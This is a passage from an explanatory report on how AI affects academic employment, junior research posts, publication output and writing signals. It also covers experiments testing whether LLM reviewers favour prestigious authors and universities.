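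In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five indices, including Tomlinson and colleagues' scores and an earlier index by Felten and colleagues, to sort occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. The bureau warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that the levels do not forecast job losses, wages or even whether employers will adopt AI. All five indices treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks or abilities, but Garicano's work suggests that jobs survive automation best when their tasks are hard to separate.

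The scores also leave out demand, budgets and law. Neither California's requirement for a human instructor of record nor a university's deficit changes a lecturer's score. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose.

Employment trends in occupations exposed to AI have been mixed so far. Slides from the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, show that occupations with the highest scores in Tomlinson and colleagues' index gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024. But Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some secretaries and salespeople lost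 the most jobs. A gap of one percentage point over one year could easily have causes other than AI, and neither result is specific to universities.

### American staff numbers and the projection to 2035

American colleges and universities had 1,378,200 teaching jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postsecondary Teachers*. The bureau expects the number to grow by 7% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. Two thirds of the new jobs are for people who teach nursing and other health subjects:

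| Subject | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Health specialties | 278,400 | +49,900 (18%) |
| Nursing | 96,100 | +16,500 (17%) |
| All other subjects | 1,003,700 | +31,800 (3%) |
| *including* computer science | 43,900 | +2,200 (5%) |
| *including* sociology | 14,600 | +300 (2%) |
| *including* foreign languages | 24,600 | +100 (0%) |
| *including* English | 69,300 | 0 |
| *including* history | 23,200 | 0 |

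Outside the health subjects, university teaching is therefore expected to grow no faster than the average occupation. English, foreign languages and history, the three subjects with almost no projected growth, also came right after telemarketers in Felten and colleagues' ranking. This is probably a coincidence, since American students were moving away from the humanities long before ChatGPT.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projection is weak evidence that AI will not reduce the number of academic jobs, because the Bureau mostly assumes that technology will change work at about the same pace as in the past. It adjusts for a new technology only when the evidence is convincing, and it describes the uncertainty about AI as very high.

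Universities could also shrink without dismissing anyone. The bureau expects about 103,300 openings a year, but fewer than 10,000 of them come from growth. The other 93,000 or so a year come from people retiring or changing occupation. If universities left one in ten of those vacancies unfilled, they would lose about 93,000 jobs over the decade, which would cancel nearly all of the projected growth.

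The bureau counts part-time jobs the same as full-time ones, and it expects colleges to hire more part-time teachers as enrolment grows. The number of jobs could therefore rise while paid hours stay flat.

### British redundancies and their stated causes

British universities are already cutting jobs, although estimates of how many vary. GB News' *UK universities face biggest crisis in decades as 30,000 jobs disappear* puts the loss at around 30,000 posts in three years. Times Higher Education's *UK university job cuts put at 20,000 after full impact ‘hidden’* reports an estimate by Rebecca Harrison, a former lecturer, and David Harvie, a former treasurer of the lecturers' union. They calculate that compulsory redundancies have affected 8,900 people and "back-door" ones, such as voluntary severance, another 11,500. Neither figure is an official count. Harrison and Harvie extrapolated from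 a survey of 349 staff at 97 institutions, and people at universities with large cuts were probably more likely to answer.

The universities say they are cutting jobs for financial reasons. Nottingham, which plans to cut about 600 posts, or 8% of its workforce, cited "significant financial challenges". GB News reports that the number of international students fell by 10% in 2025–26, the second consecutive annual decline, because of tighter visa rules and economic trouble in countries such as Nigeria. These students usually pay much higher fees than British students, so universities lose a lot of income when fewer enrol.

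In early 2026, Times Higher Education asked British university staff whether they feared losing their jobs to AI within three years. About 19% agreed, 55% disagreed and 21% were neutral (*AI risk to university jobs despite staff believing roles are safe*, 2026). Among academics, 11% agreed, compared with 20% of professional services staff, such as administrators and librarians.

Times Higher Education's *UK university staff* (2026) reports that the survey was an open call and that more than 900 people had answered by late February. A survey about redundancies probably attracts people who have seen some, so it is striking that so few feared AI. But respondents may have expected to lose their jobs for other reasons first.

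The difference between academics and professional services staff makes sense. In Times Higher Education's *‘Painful job losses likely’ as AI fills university admin roles* (2025), the policy analyst Ant Bagshaw argues that AI can write many of the reports, agendas, policies and minutes that universities produce, and that this will probably reduce the number of jobs. The Claude records are consistent with his argument, since users delegated financial administration far more often than teaching.

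Several respondents worried more about managers' claims for AI than about its actual abilities. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, calls much supposed AI-driven job loss "AI washing", in which employers present cuts caused by money troubles as automation. Patrice Seuwou of the University of Northampton fears that universities will use AI to justify merging posts and giving the remaining staff more work.

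Using AI as an excuse for job cuts can lead a university to cut more posts than it otherwise would. If it would have made the same cuts anyway, AI has had no effect on employment. But suppose a dean wants to cut four posts, and the faculty board would accept only two because somebody has to do the marking. If the dean persuades the board that software can do it, two more people lose their jobs because of AI, even if the software later turns out to mark badly.

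### How to separate AI from budget cuts

Jump (2026), in *HE has given me a good career*, quotes an academic whose English literature department shrank from 30 people to 8. English teachers had the second-highest exposure score in Felten and colleagues' ranking, so a researcher who compared these scores with job losses would count the 22 lost posts as evidence that AI destroys academic jobs. But the department could equally have shrunk because it had too few students.

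LLMs spread through universities in the same years that Britain tightened its visa rules, and in 2025 the US government cancelled or froze many research grants. Any of these changes could explain a fall in staff numbers after 2022, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI.

Economists often deal with such problems by comparing exposed and unexposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares the most and least exposed quarters of occupations across the labour market, ranked by an index that Felten and colleagues built before ChatGPT. The comparison is convincing only if nothing else affected the exposed occupations in particular. It would work badly for universities, because visa rules that lead to lecturers losing their jobs have little effect on less exposed occupations such as roofing.

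A better comparison would stay within universities and look at paid hours for work that AI can and cannot do. Suppose a university gives AI marking software to half of its science departments this year, chosen at random, and to the other half next year. Running laboratory classes serves as a comparison because the software cannot do it. The figures are invented:

| Change in paid hours per student | Marking | Running laboratory classes |
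|---|---|---|
| Departments with the software | −30% | −12% |
| Departments still waiting for it | −15% | −10% |

effect of AI = (−30 − (−12)) − (−15 − (−10)) = −18 − (−5) = −13 percentage points

Marking hours fell by 30% in the departments with the software, but AI caused only 13 percentage points of that fall. Budget cuts also reduced hours for laboratory classes, and the departments without the software also cut marking more than laboratory work. Calculating hours per student removes the direct effect of falling enrolment. Departments received the software in random order, which matters because a department in financial trouble might otherwise both buy the software and cut its staff.

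A trial like the one Li and colleagues ran across 19 universities could collect payroll records as well as exam scores at little extra cost, but it would not count the jobs that a new institution like the London School of Innovation never creates.

### Teaching assistants, research assistants and postdocs

Luckin thinks senior academics are relatively safe, while junior staff and contractors are more exposed. She warns that if universities cut these "gateway positions", nobody will be able to replace today's senior experts when they retire.

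Evidence from other industries gives this some support. Tomlinson and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found less hiring of young workers in particular roles, but they also cite studies that found little or no effect on earnings, hours or unemployment. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) suggests that hiring may fall because AI often helps inexperienced workers most, so a firm can produce as much as before with fewer new hires. In a university, one second-year doctoral student using AI might do work that used to need two.

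Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has changed the number of junior academic posts. The effect probably depends on who pays for them. TAs come out of a teaching budget, so a department or dean who saves on marking can spend the money on something else. The figures on how recent US doctorate recipients supported themselves give an idea of what is at stake. Suppose universities cut a quarter of the TA posts that support doctoral students and do not replace the funding:

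| Field | Doctorate recipients supported mainly by TA posts | Fall in funded doctoral places |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 63.1% | 16% |
| Humanities | 39.6% | 10% |
| Engineering | 10.3% | 3% |

Research assistants are usually paid from a professor's grant. If AI cleans the data and writes the code, the professor normally keeps the money for the project and can give the assistant harder work. Research assistants' jobs may therefore be safer than those of teaching assistants until the professor applies for the next grant and requests funding for fewer assistants. They are much more vulnerable to cuts in research funding. In engineering, where most doctoral students rely on these posts, a frozen grant can eliminate a doctoral place that AI would not have affected.

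Admissions are a better measure of AI's effect on doctoral student numbers than degrees awarded. An American doctorate often takes five or six years, so most people who finished in 2024 started well before ChatGPT existed. The number of degrees will not fully reflect today's admissions until the early 2030s. Admissions figures for 2025 are hard to interpret too, because some American universities admitted fewer doctoral students that year out of concern about federal research funding.

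Postdoctoral posts usually last two or three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A laboratory that no longer needs a postdoc can let the contract run out, so the lost post may never appear in a count of redundancies. To find such losses, researchers would have to track how many new postdocs each laboratory hires per dollar of grant money, to account for cuts in funding.

### Whether juniors need the routine work

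Luckin's warning assumes that juniors learn from routine work and would not learn the same things another way. The first assumption is plausible, but they probably learn less as the work repeats. A TA who marks 400 scripts is likely to learn more about students' mistakes from the first 50 than from the last 50. If the TA marked 50 and software marked the other 350, the TA could still get most of the training, as long as the university kept the post. Cutting the post would be much worse, because the TA would lose the training, the pay and perhaps the doctoral place.

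Some replacements for TAs' routine work, such as leading tutorials like those at Stanford, could teach them more than that work did. But large public universities would have to hire more TAs to offer such tutorials, so they are unlikely to do so just because marking has become cheaper.

Juniors could also keep their posts but learn less. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse without it. A TA who spends a term approving the software's comments might likewise be poor at writing comments alone. A university could test this by randomly assigning new TAs to mark with or without AI for a term, then asking all of them to comment on the same unfamiliar essays unaided. Experienced teachers would compare the comments without knowing which TAs had used AI.

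A shortage of senior academics is a more distant risk in most subjects. Tenured posts are so scarce that universities could fill them even if they trained noticeably fewer people. Projected demand for teachers is strongest in nursing and other health subjects, where losing TA posts would matter less because teachers often come from clinical work. In mathematics, a smaller doctoral intake would first affect applicants who cannot pay for a doctorate themselves, including some who would have become the best researchers.

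## Publication records and bias tests: who gains standing when AI writes and reviews

If AI makes polished writing easy to produce, signalling theory predicts that polish will become a weaker sign of a researcher's ability and that readers will rely more on prestige. Researchers can use publication records to test the first part of this prediction and to see whose output rises most with AI. To test whether AI reviewers favour famous names, researchers have changed the author or university on a manuscript while keeping the text the same.

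### Output after researchers start using LLMs

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 to arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They built a word-frequency detector from older abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and counted an author as an LLM user from the first abstract it flagged. They then compared each user's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

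Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. These figures exclude the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway. The gains were largest for people who probably find writing in English hardest. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and by about 89% on the other two archives. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a rough guide to first language, since an Asian American may speak only English.

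Suppose these two groups each posted 100 papers a year on SSRN, and everyone in both started using LLMs. The first group would post about 189 papers and the second about 146, so the first group's share of the combined total would rise from 50% to 56%. Journals would not necessarily accept more of its papers, though, because most journals publish a limited number.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in biomedical research, where LLM-assisted papers more often have first authors outside English-speaking countries. It also warns that the best writing tools may go to researchers who can pay for them, which could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions.

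LLMs may not have caused all of the extra output. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts written without AI. An author who writes one paper has a 5% chance of a false flag, but one who writes six has a 26% chance:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

People in a productive spell are therefore more likely to look like new LLM users, even if they have never used one. Others may turn to an LLM because they already have several sets of results to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The increase did persist when they changed the detection method and the threshold.

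LLM use has spread considerably since June 2024. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that by summer 2026 between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing. If half of all economists wrote 60% more, the field would produce about 30% more papers. He finds substantial but uneven growth in working papers, and less dramatic growth in the data he obtained on journal and conference submissions. Some of the individual gains may therefore reflect selection, or economists may be posting more papers without submitting them all.

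### Whether polished writing still signals good work

Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which combines the length of sentences and words:

Flesch score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. A much harder to read abstract, with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word, scores about 7. The researchers then checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

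Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without LLMs, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared with two other measures of complexity and with promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it does not depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

The measures have weaknesses. Papers had at most eighteen months to be published, which is a short time, particularly in economics, where review can take two years. Reviewers may also have recognised typical LLM prose and marked it down, in which case the reversal partly reflects their dislike of the style. And complex prose is only one kind of polished prose, since skilled writers often make difficult ideas easy to read.

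An editor who can't tell which papers had AI help sees both kinds mixed together. Suppose slightly more complex writing goes with a 2-point higher chance of publication for human-written papers and a 2-point lower chance for LLM-assisted ones. If a quarter of submissions are LLM-assisted, complexity still tells the editor something:

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point

At half of submissions it tells the editor nothing. On Goldsmith-Pinkham's estimate, economics is somewhere between the two.

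Editors could also once assume that someone had thought a project worth months of work. Lemire (2026), who edits an established journal, writes in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that a science paper used to take massive effort, and even a highly productive professor might produce only five solid manuscripts a year. An author who can write a paper in a week has less reason to drop a weak idea.

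### AI methods and scientific careers

A much larger study covers AI tools that are mostly older than LLMs. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts whether a paper used AI methods, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are statistical techniques for sorting and simplifying data. Chemists who used ChatGPT only to tidy up their English would not normally count as AI users.

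The differences between AI users and other scientists were large:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many | |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many | |
| Expected years until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per paper | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per paper | 3.58 | 4.01 |

Hao and colleagues also found AI papers more often in the most cited journals. But much of the advantage could be selection, because they sorted scientists by whether they had published an AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. The invented figures below assume that AI has no effect on output, and that each paper has a 0.75% chance of using it:

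| Papers in career | Researchers | With at least one AI paper | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 850 | 25 | 825 |
| 40 | 150 | 39 | 111 |
| Average papers per researcher | | 26 | 8 |

Scientists who use AI have published about three times as much as those who don't, but AI may not be the reason. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This removes some of the selection bias, but two scientists who start out equal can still diverge because one wins a large grant. AI's effect on output could be anywhere from nothing to substantial.

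Hao and colleagues measure the 1.37-year gap in reaching leadership by treating a paper's last author as its leader, the usual convention in these fields. AI papers average about 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers. If the last place were assigned at random, each author would have an 18% chance of it on an AI paper and a 14.5% chance on another paper. Smaller teams could therefore make junior scientists "leaders" sooner without giving them more responsibility. The career analysis also leaves out anyone who was still publishing after 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about LLMs.

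The team sizes matter more for the academic career ladder. AI papers had 31% fewer junior scientists but only 11% fewer established ones. If AI caused this, laboratories would have to produce 45% more papers to keep the same number of juniors involved (2.89 ÷ 1.99 ≈ 1.45). The juniors who remained might do well, as the faster promotions suggest, while others never got a place. But computational projects may always have needed fewer juniors than experiments with animals or chemicals, and the study cannot separate that from an effect of AI.

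### Narrower topics and neglected ones

Hao and colleagues also measured how widely research ranges. They used a language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and then measured the distance across equal-sized batches of papers. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so researchers were focusing on the same results but building less on each other's work. AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data.

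AI can also provide data where there was little. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. A researcher outside the main laboratories can now work on a neglected protein without first spending years determining its structure. Hill and Stein's comparison is better than that of Hao and colleagues, because AlphaFold gave much more new information about some proteins than about others. But AlphaFold is one tool in one field, and early drug development has not yet moved towards the neglected proteins.

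LLMs may also lead researchers to less famous work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started using LLMs cited work that was about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. This counts against the fear that LLMs only recommend the classics, although the differences are small.

### Changing only the name or the university

A researcher gains less from writing more papers if an AI reviewer marks them down for coming from a little-known university. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, tested this with 330 papers from 110 economics journals. They made 27 versions of each paper. One was anonymous, 20 had the name of a leading economist or an invented person, and six had the name of a university. Four LLMs recommended whether a top journal should publish each version, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as it is).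 The first four rows show how much the score differed from that of the anonymous version:

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
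| *Papers from journals ranked 76–100, compared with 1–25* | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.27 |

The last row gives a sense of scale. Changing a paper's affiliation from Chulalongkorn to MIT raised its score by 0.12 to 0.26 points, between a third and nearly half of the gap between papers in the top journals and papers in much lower-ranked ones. Famous universities affected Claude's scores, though famous author names did not.

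Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a similar test in which nine LLMs rated 252 computer science papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They compared each paper's rating under each of eight highly ranked universities with its rating under each of eight lower-ranked ones. Between 65% and 97% of these comparisons were ties, depending on the model and on whether ICLR had accepted the papers. When the ratings differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked university more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, rated rejected papers higher under the highly ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons and higher under the lower-ranked one in 7.6%.

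Ties can conceal a preference. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible score and normally outputs the most likely one, but researchers can also calculate the average:

soft rating = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a model gives a paper from a strong university a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the same paper from a weak university 55% and 45%. It outputs a 6 both times, but the soft ratings, which average the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, are 5.60 and 5.55. Ministral 8B's soft rating was higher for the strong university in 68.6% of comparisons of accepted papers and for the weak one in 26.6%, although its final ratings were almost always tied. Differences this small matter little for a single paper, but they could affect the results at a conference that ranks thousands of papers by such averages.

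The university named on a paper had a modest effect on decisions, even in QwQ 32B, a model that was fairly sensitive to it. QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected when they listed a strong university, and 17.5% when they listed a weak one. The models also preferred senior researchers to undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in leading venues to authors with none. ICLR hides authors' names from its reviewers, so these biases are a concern for venues that do not.

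Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a smaller effect with GPT-4o mini. They took ten articles from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and attributed them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a less famous public university in the same state. Quality scores were about 1% lower for the less famous universities when the LLM acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which barely reaches statistical significance. The study collected more than 400,000 responses, but they covered only ten papers, all good enough for a leading journal. A famous university may matter more for a borderline paper.

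Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no institutional bias when two open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One model gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to papers from highly ranked institutions and 7.38 to papers from invented institutions with modest-sounding names. The other model's averages were just as close. But neither model was useful as a reviewer, because both gave good and bad papers nearly the same scores. When they saw only the text of anonymous papers, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

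Prestige also affects which papers an LLM recommends to readers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that altering only details such as the journal and the authors' institution changed 39.2% of recommendations. The journal or conference mattered more than the institution. Leading commercial models were less affected than small open-weight ones. The review experiments mostly used small or older models, so the best current systems may be less biased, but nobody seems to have repeated these tests on them.

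### Human reviewers and hidden identities

Human reviewers show bias, so the standard for AI to beat is low. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins and colleagues reported an experiment at a computer science conference in which some reviewers could see who had written a paper and others could not. Those who could see had 1.58 times the odds of recommending papers from top universities, which would raise a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 35%.

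Huber and colleagues found an even larger effect in 2022, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe. They invited 3,300 potential reviewers to assess a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known young researcher, and varied which name the reviewers saw:

| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.6% |
| No name | 48.2% |
| Little-known researcher | 65.4% |

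The difference between the two names is 43 percentage points, compared with half a point between famous and less famous universities in Howell and colleagues' test. This does not prove that LLMs are fairer, because the tests differed in other ways. Huber and colleagues used a single unpublished manuscript, on which reviewers could easily disagree, and reviewers can infer more about a person from a Nobel prize than from a Harvard address. A fair comparison would give people and LLMs the same unpublished manuscripts with the same names on them.

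Journals can reduce both kinds of bias by hiding names. According to Howell and colleagues, a randomized trial at a leading economics journal found that authors from top universities had lower acceptance rates when reviewers couldn't see who they were. But human reviewers often recognise well-known authors anyway. Howell and colleagues think LLMs are easier to blind, because a model has only the text it receives.

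Keeping an AI review blind is harder than it sounds. When the researchers prepared their test, GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten articles, without internet access, because earlier versions or press coverage had been in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the articles. An AI reviewer with web access, like those in the AAAI-26 and Harvard experiments, could also find a preprint with the authors' names on it. A journal that wants a blind AI review would have to block such searches, which would also make it harder for the AI to check whether the work is new.

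### Two forecasts about prestige

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on "author pedigree and institutional affiliation", which would undo some of the gains for outsiders. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, likewise expects people to go back to trusting names and records where nobody has the resources to check the work.

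The opposite forecast is that AI will give outsiders the help that insiders get from colleagues, a possibility Kusumegi et al. also raise. A researcher at a small university may have no colleague who can say which experiment reviewers will expect or which journal would suit the paper, but can get such advice from an LLM at no extra cost. Cheap AI reviews could also help editors recognise good work from unknown authors.

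Both forecasts follow from the same reasoning about evidence, with different assumptions about AI. Suppose an editor judges papers by the author's university, the quality of the writing and a quick look at the content. If the errors in these three signs are independent, the editor should weight each by its reliability (the inverse of the variance of its errors):

weight on university = reliability of university ÷ total reliability of all three signs

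| | University | Writing | Content | Weight on university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Writing says nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Editors also have less time per paper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| AI reviews make judgements of content more reliable | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% |

In this example, prestige loses influence only if AI makes judgements of content more than twice as reliable. King and Worthington's experiment gives some reason to expect a large improvement, since AI reviews contained about a third as many factual errors as paid experts' reviews. But if the AI has seen the author's university, its judgement is no longer independent of prestige, and the editor counts prestige twice.

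Polished writing has become a weaker sign of quality, and researchers who find English difficult seem to have increased their output the most. But nobody seems to have measured whether editors have relied more on prestige since 2023. Researchers could check by comparing journals that show reviewers the authors' names with journals that hide them. If editors do rely more on prestige, famous universities' share of accepted papers should have risen more at the journals that show names. If blinded AI reviews reduce the advantage of prestige, that share should have fallen at journals that use them.

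### From authors to universities

Academic hiring was already highly concentrated before LLMs. Wapman and colleagues found that 20.4% of American universities had trained 80% of the faculty with American doctorates, and that five universities had trained about one in eight of them. Depending on the field, only 5% to 23% of faculty worked at a more prestigious university than the one that had awarded their doctorate.

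If hiring committees trust publications less, a candidate's doctoral university may count for more, and these percentages would become even more unequal. A candidate from a little-known university who used AI to publish four papers instead of two would gain nothing if the committee discounted all four. An oral examination on the work would give strong candidates from such universities a better chance. Wapman and colleagues' data end in 2020, so they provide only a baseline. Any change will be slow to appear among professors as a whole because most stay in their posts for decades, so researchers should look at new hires separately.

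Universities' standing also depends partly on publications. *If AI brings down the journal system* (Woelert, 2026) gives the opinion that university rankings, which rely on the publishing system, are likely to fall with it. Rankings could still influence students after losing their value as a measure of quality, because students would have little else to go by. A loss of trust in rankings might favour the oldest universities, whose reputations don't depend on recent citation counts.

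Employers face a similar problem to editors. If students can get AI to write their coursework, a high grade from an unfamiliar university is weaker evidence of a graduate's ability. Employers may then rely relatively more on the name of a selective university, because its graduates passed a competitive admissions process. Hiring software may reinforce this. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Iso and colleagues, who found that LLMs making hiring decisions still favoured candidates from prestigious universities even where developers had reduced the models' demographic biases. An employer who screens applications with such a model could therefore unintentionally give more weight to the university's name.

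AI could make it cheaper for employers to test applicants directly. A software company that watches every applicant solve a new problem has less reason to care where they studied. If many employers did this, students could choose cheaper degrees, or learn from an AI tutor and skip the degree.

Enrolment figures can't yet show which of these is happening, because visa rules and economic trouble abroad are enough to explain Britain's loss of international students. The expansion of American online colleges before LLMs is a better guide, because it mainly hurt private non-selective colleges. AI could therefore reduce the value of many ordinary degrees while barely affecting the most prestigious ones. To test this, researchers could follow graduates who had similar school results but attended universities of different standing, and see whether the gap in their starting pay shrinks at employers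 that introduce skills tests.
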